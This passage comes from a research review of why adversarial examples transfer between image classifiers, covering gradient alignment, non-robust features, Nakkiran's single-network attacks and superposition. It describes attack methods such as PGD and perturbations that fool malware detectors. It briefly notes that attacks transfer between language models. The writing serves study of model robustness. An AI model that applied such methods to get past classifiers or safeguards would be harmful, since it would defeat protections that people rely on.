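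They also measured the effect of training data directly, by training each source model on ten different training sets and calculating how much its loss at a given image varied. Models whose loss varied more were worse sources on average. Sources trained on only a fifth of the data did almost as well as the rest. This is less surprising given the two-classifier illustration, where cutting one training set from 5,900 images to 1,180 lowers the cosine only from 0.97 to 0.91.

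Transferred examples can fool some models that have no useful gradient. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, misclassified many of the transferred digits. In one tree, Demontis and colleagues found a rule that classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the rule's output from 9 to 8.

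### Almost perpendicular gradients

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost perpendicular, yet large untargeted perturbations transferred between the same networks about 80% of the time. This seems to contradict the linear account.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks. Their small perturbations already fooled the source model on every image, and their large ones had about 16 times the distortion. By the equal-margin rule, a perturbation 16 times longer than necessary can succeed with a cosine of 0.06. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.06 is about 20 times larger than that, though it would look like zero in a table. This calculation is rough because a network's gradient changes over such a distance.

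A theorem by Yang and colleagues, which *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates, also suggests that low alignment between two models' gradients does little to prevent transfer. It sets an upper limit on the transfer rate of small perturbations between two models with equally smooth losses and gradients of bounded length. The limit depends on alignment through the factor 1 + √((1 + S)/2), where S is the highest cosine between the models' gradients. This factor falls only from 2 for identical gradients to 1.71 for perpendicular ones.

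The cosine can also mislead because it treats every pixel as relevant. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, robust networks have gradients close to zero at most pixels, so a better measure would compare which pixels an attacker can use, regardless of the exact gradient size there.

Two networks can have different internal weights and still have the same gradient. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives a simple case. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can use one to disturb another. The effect depends on the angles between features. Rotating the internal representation changes the weights but not these angles, so the best attack directions stay the same.

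In small trained networks, the correlations in the data largely determined whether those angles matched. When correlations linked all the features, 98% of attacks transferred between networks with different random seeds. The rate was 33% when the features were correlated in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. This is one reason training data might matter more than initial weights, though the evidence comes from artificial data.

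### Whether simpler source models work better

Demontis and colleagues recommended simple source models, because strongly regularised ones had more stable losses and, on average, better-aligned gradients. Later studies disagreed, but they did not all define "simple" the same way.

| Study | Meaning of "simpler" | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues | More strongly regularised, same learning method | Simpler sources were better on average |
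| Mao and colleagues | Fewer layers, same family of networks | A medium depth was sometimes best |
| Alecci and colleagues | Fewer weights, different architectures | Simpler sources were not always best |
| *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* | Smoother loss | Smoothness helped only if gradients stayed similar |

In tests on cloud services, Mao and colleagues found no difference between ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers as sources of adversarial examples for object recognition. Examples from VGG-16 raised the error rate by about eight percentage points more than those from VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19, which were about equal. Against a VGG-16 target of their own, the 34-layer ResNet was a better source than the shallower and deeper ones. They also pointed out that the most complex network Demontis and colleagues had used, with two hidden layers, reached only about 15% accuracy on their ten-class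 task, so a source can evidently be too simple to learn the task.

These results do not refute the original claim, since removing layers is different from regularising a fixed design. The comparison by Alecci and colleagues is an even less direct test of that claim, because they ranked AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 by number of weights, and Demontis and colleagues had warned against comparing complexity across different learning algorithms.

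Zhang, Hu and colleagues pose a more direct challenge in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. They defined smoothness by how sharply the loss curves around an image, and trained source models on adversarial examples with increasingly large perturbations. Small training perturbations improved transfer and large ones reduced it, although the loss kept getting smoother. As the perturbations grew, the source models' gradients also became less similar to the target models', and beyond a certain point this outweighed the benefit of smoothness. The advantage that Awad and colleagues found for adversarially trained source models could therefore depend on the size of the training perturbations.

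Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in gradient similarity to changes in the training data. Adversarial training adds images unlike natural ones, so the source model learns from a different distribution than the target model. To check this, they altered the source model's training data in four other ways, including blending pairs of images and cutting out patches. All four made the gradients less similar and the attacks less transferable. Their best source models combined two kinds of regularisation that don't alter the training images. One mainly smoothed the loss function, and the other kept the gradients similar.

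## Experiments built to make transfer appear or fail

Similar gradients and nearby decision boundaries help explain how two models share adversarial examples, but not why training produces these similarities. Several groups have manipulated possible causes, and their results suggest that much ordinary transfer comes from patterns in the data that many models learn to use. But an attacker can also build adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no other, and two accurate models can both be vulnerable without sharing any adversarial examples. Nearly all these experiments change the model and keep the training data fixed, so they are better evidence about transfer across models than across training sets.

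### Patterns that a small change can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that help to classify images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that the sign of f(x) tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker alters every image, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

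Suppose photographs of cats contain a faint texture of strength +0.01, and photographs of dogs contain the same texture at −0.01. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can move a cat's texture to −0.02, which is stronger evidence for "dog" than a real dog provides. A brightness difference of ±0.3 would survive the same attack. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both patterns, because both improve its accuracy.

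To test whether vulnerability depends on the data, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images of CIFAR-10 so that they mainly contained features used by an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until both produced nearly the same activity in that network's last hidden layer. A new network trained on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way was accurate on normal test images and fairly robust to attack. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

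### Training on labels that look wrong

A second experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features. It had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, choose a new class t.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as t.
4. Store the altered image with the label t. To a person, it looks like a mislabelled picture of the original class.
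5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns every image of one class to the same other class. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
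|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks did much better, although nearly all their training labels looked wrong, so the perturbations must have carried information about what the classes normally look like.

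The random labels don't rule out a contribution from robust features, which Goh (2019) investigated in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature useless, because its average is zero under both labels. The attack then makes it useful again by raising it slightly in images labelled "cat" and lowering it slightly in images labelled "dog". Goh estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%.

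The fixed rule prevents this. If every bird gets the label "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes will learn to call birds cats, and its accuracy on ordinary birds will be close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore stronger evidence for non-robust features than the higher accuracy with random labels.

Another possible explanation is that the new network just copies the first one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be reconstructing the first one's weights. They accepted that the second network learns the first one's features, as their account proposes.

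### Why the account predicts both kinds of generalisation

If an adversarial perturbation reverses a feature that helps to classify images in general, it may also fool other models that use the feature. Ilyas and colleagues described such features as "inherent to the data distribution", so networks trained on independent samples should learn similar ones. The account therefore predicts transfer across both architectures and training sets. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) explains that, on this account, an adversarial example contains non-robust features of the wrong class, which can lead a second model to the same wrong answer. Waseda and colleagues found that most fooled target models did make the same mistake as the source model.

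Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction about architecture. They trained five architectures on images made with a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule, then measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary classifiers of each architecture. The architectures that learned best from the relabelled images were also the easiest to fool.

This supports the account, but five architectures are a small sample, and something else could affect both measurements. An architecture that processes images similarly to ResNet-50 might learn more easily from ResNet-50's perturbations and also share weaknesses with it that are unrelated to useful features.

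The evidence about training sets is less direct. Ilyas and colleagues did not compare networks trained on separate samples, but they did test the networks trained on relabelled images on new images not used in training. If the perturbations had contained only coincidences from the training sample, such as the brighter corner in the ostrich example at the start, learning from them would not have helped on new images. The accuracies of 43.7% and 64.4% rule that out, but the perturbations could still reflect quirks of the whole collection, since the training and test images both come from it.

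The account also doesn't predict how much transfer to expect. Two networks could each learn some of the available non-robust features but share only a few. That would fit the partial transfer that Szegedy et al. (2013) found between networks trained on different halves of MNIST.

### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

Preetum Nakkiran was one of several researchers who replied to the paper in the online journal *Distill*. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), he built adversarial examples that exploit the peculiarities of a single network. His method needs the network under attack, f, and ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, trained for the same task. For an image with correct class y and chosen wrong class t, it looks for a small perturbation r that minimises:

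loss of f(x + r) for class t + average loss of fᵢ(x + r) for class y

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. Any change that causes errors in networks generally raises the second term, so the search favours changes that affect only f.

All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. Nakkiran tested the resulting images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the search. The table compares his method with PGD, the standard multi-step attack. For both percentages, an attack is successful only if the network predicts the chosen wrong class.

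| Limit on the perturbation | Method | Success on the source | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| 8/255 per pixel | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Distortion of 0.045 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Distortion of 0.045 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The new method fooled the source network almost as reliably as PGD did, but its examples hardly ever transferred. An attack that reliably fools one network may therefore fail on another, even one with the same architecture and training data. A new network could have made some other mistake, which these figures would not include, but the second term in the search makes that less likely.

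The PGD results also measure transfer between networks that differ only in their random starting point, a comparison missing from the 2013 paper. Half to four-fifths of the examples made the second network predict the attacker's chosen class. Liu and colleagues had found a rate of at most 4% between different ImageNet architectures, although that task has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has only ten.

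### What another network can learn from them

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of adversarial example. He labelled each image as the class after its own in the list. A network that learned from the perturbations should label ordinary test images correctly, while one that learned from the visible objects should label them as the next class.

| Training images | Limit | Correct class | Next class in the list |
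|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 8/255 per pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's examples | 8/255 per pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD examples | Distortion of 0.045 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's examples | Distortion of 0.045 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned almost entirely from the visible objects. Once the perturbations lacked the features that other networks respond to, a new network could learn almost nothing from them. This result is stronger evidence for the link between transfer and shared features than the comparison of five architectures, because only the method of making the examples changed.

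The PGD rows also qualify the original result. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues said that networks trained on their relabelled data relied more on the non-robust features than on the robust ones. Nakkiran found the reverse with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. His network chose the label that training had paired with the visible object 40.4% of the time and the correct class 23.7% of the time. The perturbations contained useful information, but how much a new network relied on it depended on how Nakkiran made them.

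Nakkiran also gave an example of vulnerability caused by overfitting, where a network learns chance details of its training set. Each image is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 at each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by only 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

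He did not test whether these adversarial examples transfer. They would be a good test of generalisation across training sets, because they probably depend partly on which images had wrong labels, and a network trained on another sample would have memorised different images.

### Which claims survive

Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's examples. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing flaws in individual models would therefore not make those models robust. They also added his examples to their plot of five architectures. The examples taught a new network almost nothing and almost never transferred, so they fell close to the existing trend line.

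The claims that standard attacks often exploit useful features and that those features are linked to transfer still hold after this exchange, but the general claim that adversarial examples are features does not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for adversarial examples that don't directly use non-robust features and instead exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

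Nakkiran also objected to the definition itself. For any robust feature, one can invent a non-robust one that has the same value on every natural image but changes wildly when the image is altered. The definition would count this feature as useful, although its fragile part tells a classifier nothing about the class. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledged the related problem of features that combine a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one, but replied that such features could not explain their experiment. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained by the fixed rule would connect the useful part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. The definition is too broad, but the relabelling result does not depend on it.

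Engstrom and colleagues also acknowledged that some useful features may be learnable only by certain architectures. If so, a feature can be a real property of the data and still produce adversarial examples that fail to transfer to another architecture.

### Perturbations computed without a model

Tramèr and colleagues had already explored that possibility in 2017. Their measurements of shared adversarial directions suggested that whenever two models are accurate on a task and both are vulnerable, adversarial examples for one will fool the other. They looked for conditions under which this holds, then built a dataset on which it fails.

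For the first part, they used MNIST 3s and 7s and computed a perturbation without using any classifier. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, then moved each digit in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The perturbation had a distortion of about 0.14. The altered digits were still easy to read, although some contained a faint trace of the other digit.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
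|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Non-convolutional network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Tramèr and colleagues proved that this kind of perturbation must fool a classifier on some inputs if two conditions hold. The classifier's final weights must align well enough with the difference between the class averages in its internal representation, and moving the image must move that representation in roughly the direction of that difference. All the classifiers met the second condition except the convolutional network, which still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits.

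This experiment separates the data from the model unusually well because the perturbation has no source model whose peculiarities it could exploit. The average of thousands of digits changes very little between random samples, so almost the same perturbation should work on classifiers trained on new samples, though Tramèr and colleagues did not test this. The perturbation is about as large as the largest average perturbation in the 2013 cross-model table, so the result shows that a shared weakness exists, but not that minimal perturbations exploit it.

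The method also fooled models on a very different task, detecting malicious Android apps. Tramèr and colleagues changed an average of fewer than ten of each app's 1,000 yes-or-no features. Accuracy fell from more than 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

### Two vulnerable models with different weaknesses

To make transfer fail, Tramèr and colleagues added a pattern that only one kind of model could use. They began with a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also multiply pairs of pixels. Both were more than 98% accurate on ordinary 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

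They then changed two pixels in the centre of every training image. In a 3, one was positive and the other negative. In a 7, both had the same sign. Neither pixel predicted the digit by itself, so the linear classifier did not use them. Their product was always negative for a 3 and positive for a 7, so the quadratic classifier could identify the digit from the product alone.

Both classifiers were still vulnerable to small changes, but no longer to the same ones. Ordinary adversarial perturbations fooled the linear classifier, while reversing the sign of the product of the two centre pixels fooled the quadratic one. (The paper describes this as flipping the sign of the two pixels, but flipping both would leave their product unchanged, so only one can flip.) Neither perturbation transferred, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

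The two classifiers learned from the same images, so this is a failure of cross-model generalisation. Cross-training-set generalisation should still hold, because a second quadratic classifier trained on new images with the same artefact would presumably learn to use the same product. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this.

The example fits the non-robust features account if that account allows for differences between architectures. The product of the two pixels is a useful feature of the data, and a small change reverses it, but the linear classifier cannot compute it. The artefact is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset has a similar property.

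### The same function in rotated representations

Two networks can compute exactly the same function in different ways internally. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used this fact to separate attacks on a network's input from attacks on its internal representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

Let the first network compute f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation of image x and w is a list of weights. The second network transforms the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

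φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

If an attacker adds a perturbation r to the image, the second network's output is:

w̃ · φ̃(x + r) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x + r) = w · φ(x + r)

The second network's output is identical to the first's, so every perturbation of the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a perturbation s directly to each network's representation, the first network's output changes by w · s and the second's by w · Qs. These changes will differ unless the two representations happen to be aligned.

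Gupta and colleagues worked out how much they differ when Q is a random rotation or reflection. For a given length, the best s against the first network points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is then:

R = (w · Qw)/‖w‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and Qw. If the representation has H dimensions, the average of R is zero and its variance is 1/H. As H grows, θ approaches 90 degrees and cos θ approaches zero. The attack is as likely to push the second network in the wrong direction as in the right one.

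The average size of R is about √(2/πH), where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 512 dimensions, as in the last representation in ResNet-18, only about 3.5% of the effect typically remains. The chance of strong transfer falls exponentially with H, but the average size of R falls only in proportion to 1/√H. Gupta and colleagues' statement that the harm falls exponentially is therefore true of the chance of strong transfer but not of the average. At 512 dimensions, their bound implies that the chance of the attack keeping at least a fifth of its effect, in either direction, is below one in 10,000.

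The proof shows that an adversarial example can transfer between networks with quite different weights and internal representations, because both networks receive the same altered image. But it assumes that the networks compute the same function, which guarantees perfect transfer. Separately trained networks compute different functions, and the proof does not explain why those functions should be similar enough to share weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

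### Ten networks with different random seeds

Gupta and colleagues then compared the two kinds of attack on real image classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed, as in Nakkiran's PGD test.

They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would move all of them into a chosen target class. They ran the search against one, three, five or seven networks at once and tested the perturbation on networks left out of the search. They perturbed the images in one version and the output of a hidden layer in the other. Success again meant that the network chose the target class.

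Perturbations of the images fooled new networks about as often as they fooled the source networks, or slightly less often. Perturbations of hidden layers also fooled the source networks but usually failed on new ones. They transferred best from the first hidden layer tested, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. Neither larger perturbations nor more source networks appeared to help.

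The contrast between input and internal attacks fits the proof, but the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary adversarial examples. The perturbation limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 per number. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit is about eight times the 8/255 that Nakkiran used, and the largest would let the attacker replace the whole image with a picture of the chosen class, which any accurate network would assign to that class. Nakkiran's rates of 52.1% and 82.5%, with much smaller perturbations, are better estimates of transfer between networks that differ only in seed.

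Gupta and colleagues found the same broad pattern in language models, including those that accept images. Attacks on text could transfer between models, but attacks on internal representations generally transferred only when the models' representations were closely aligned.

### More features than dimensions

Two groups have recently traced adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. The features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can make it add up by slightly activating many features in a carefully chosen combination.

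Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, images altered by a multi-step attack activated about 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did, as measured by a second network trained to identify those features.

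Gorton and Lewis listed transfer among six phenomena they thought superposition could explain. Their experiments measured only vulnerability and superposition within each network, so they provide no direct evidence about transfer.

The other group, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), did measure it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (the later title of the work on overlapping features discussed earlier), they trained small networks to find which of several classes had the most evidence. Each network passed the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The account predicts that the best perturbation for changing class j into class k will alter each input according to how much its internal direction overlaps with the difference between the directions for k and j. The perturbations that PGD found matched this prediction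 closely, with an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random directions.

Transfer between these networks was rare when their inputs varied independently, more common when the inputs were correlated in pairs and almost certain when correlations linked them all. In the last dataset, Stevinson and colleagues arranged the classes in a ring, with neighbours often active together. A network could arrange the classes well in only a few ways when trained on the ring, but in many equally good ways when the inputs were independent.

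They compared networks trained from different random seeds by correlating the angles between their class directions. The correlations were about 0.17 for independent inputs, 0.25 to 0.47 for pairs and 0.80 to 0.92 for the ring, and transfer rose with the correlation. However, both networks in each comparison learned from the same kind of data, so the experiment does not measure the effect of different training sets.

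Stevinson and colleagues also removed superposition by giving the layer one dimension per class, and then found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any perturbation size they tested. Ilyas and colleagues had instead removed much of a network's vulnerability by changing its training data. On the superposition account, unlike the non-robust features account, a feature's fragility depends on how a network stores it, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

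Widening the layer did not have the same effect in image classifiers. For vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a weak attack was 11.5% when the layer before the final classification had two dimensions and 13.8% when it had ten, which is enough for every class to have its own direction. So overlap between class directions in that layer can't explain most of the vulnerability, although features may also overlap in earlier layers.

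These classifiers provide only indirect evidence about transfer, because Stevinson and colleagues did not report a transfer test for them. They trained five classifiers from different seeds for each setting and found similar patterns of overlap, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions. If the account is right, adversarial examples should transfer between such networks.

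They found an exception in a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10. It made almost no errors, and the arrangement of its classes varied randomly from one run to the next. Bortsova and colleagues found much more transfer between retinal classifiers when both had been pretrained. This would be surprising if transfer depended mainly on the arrangement of classes, because pretrained networks whose arrangements vary randomly should then share few adversarial examples. A likely explanation is that pretrained networks share weaknesses in their earlier layers, which the arrangement of classes at the end does not capture.
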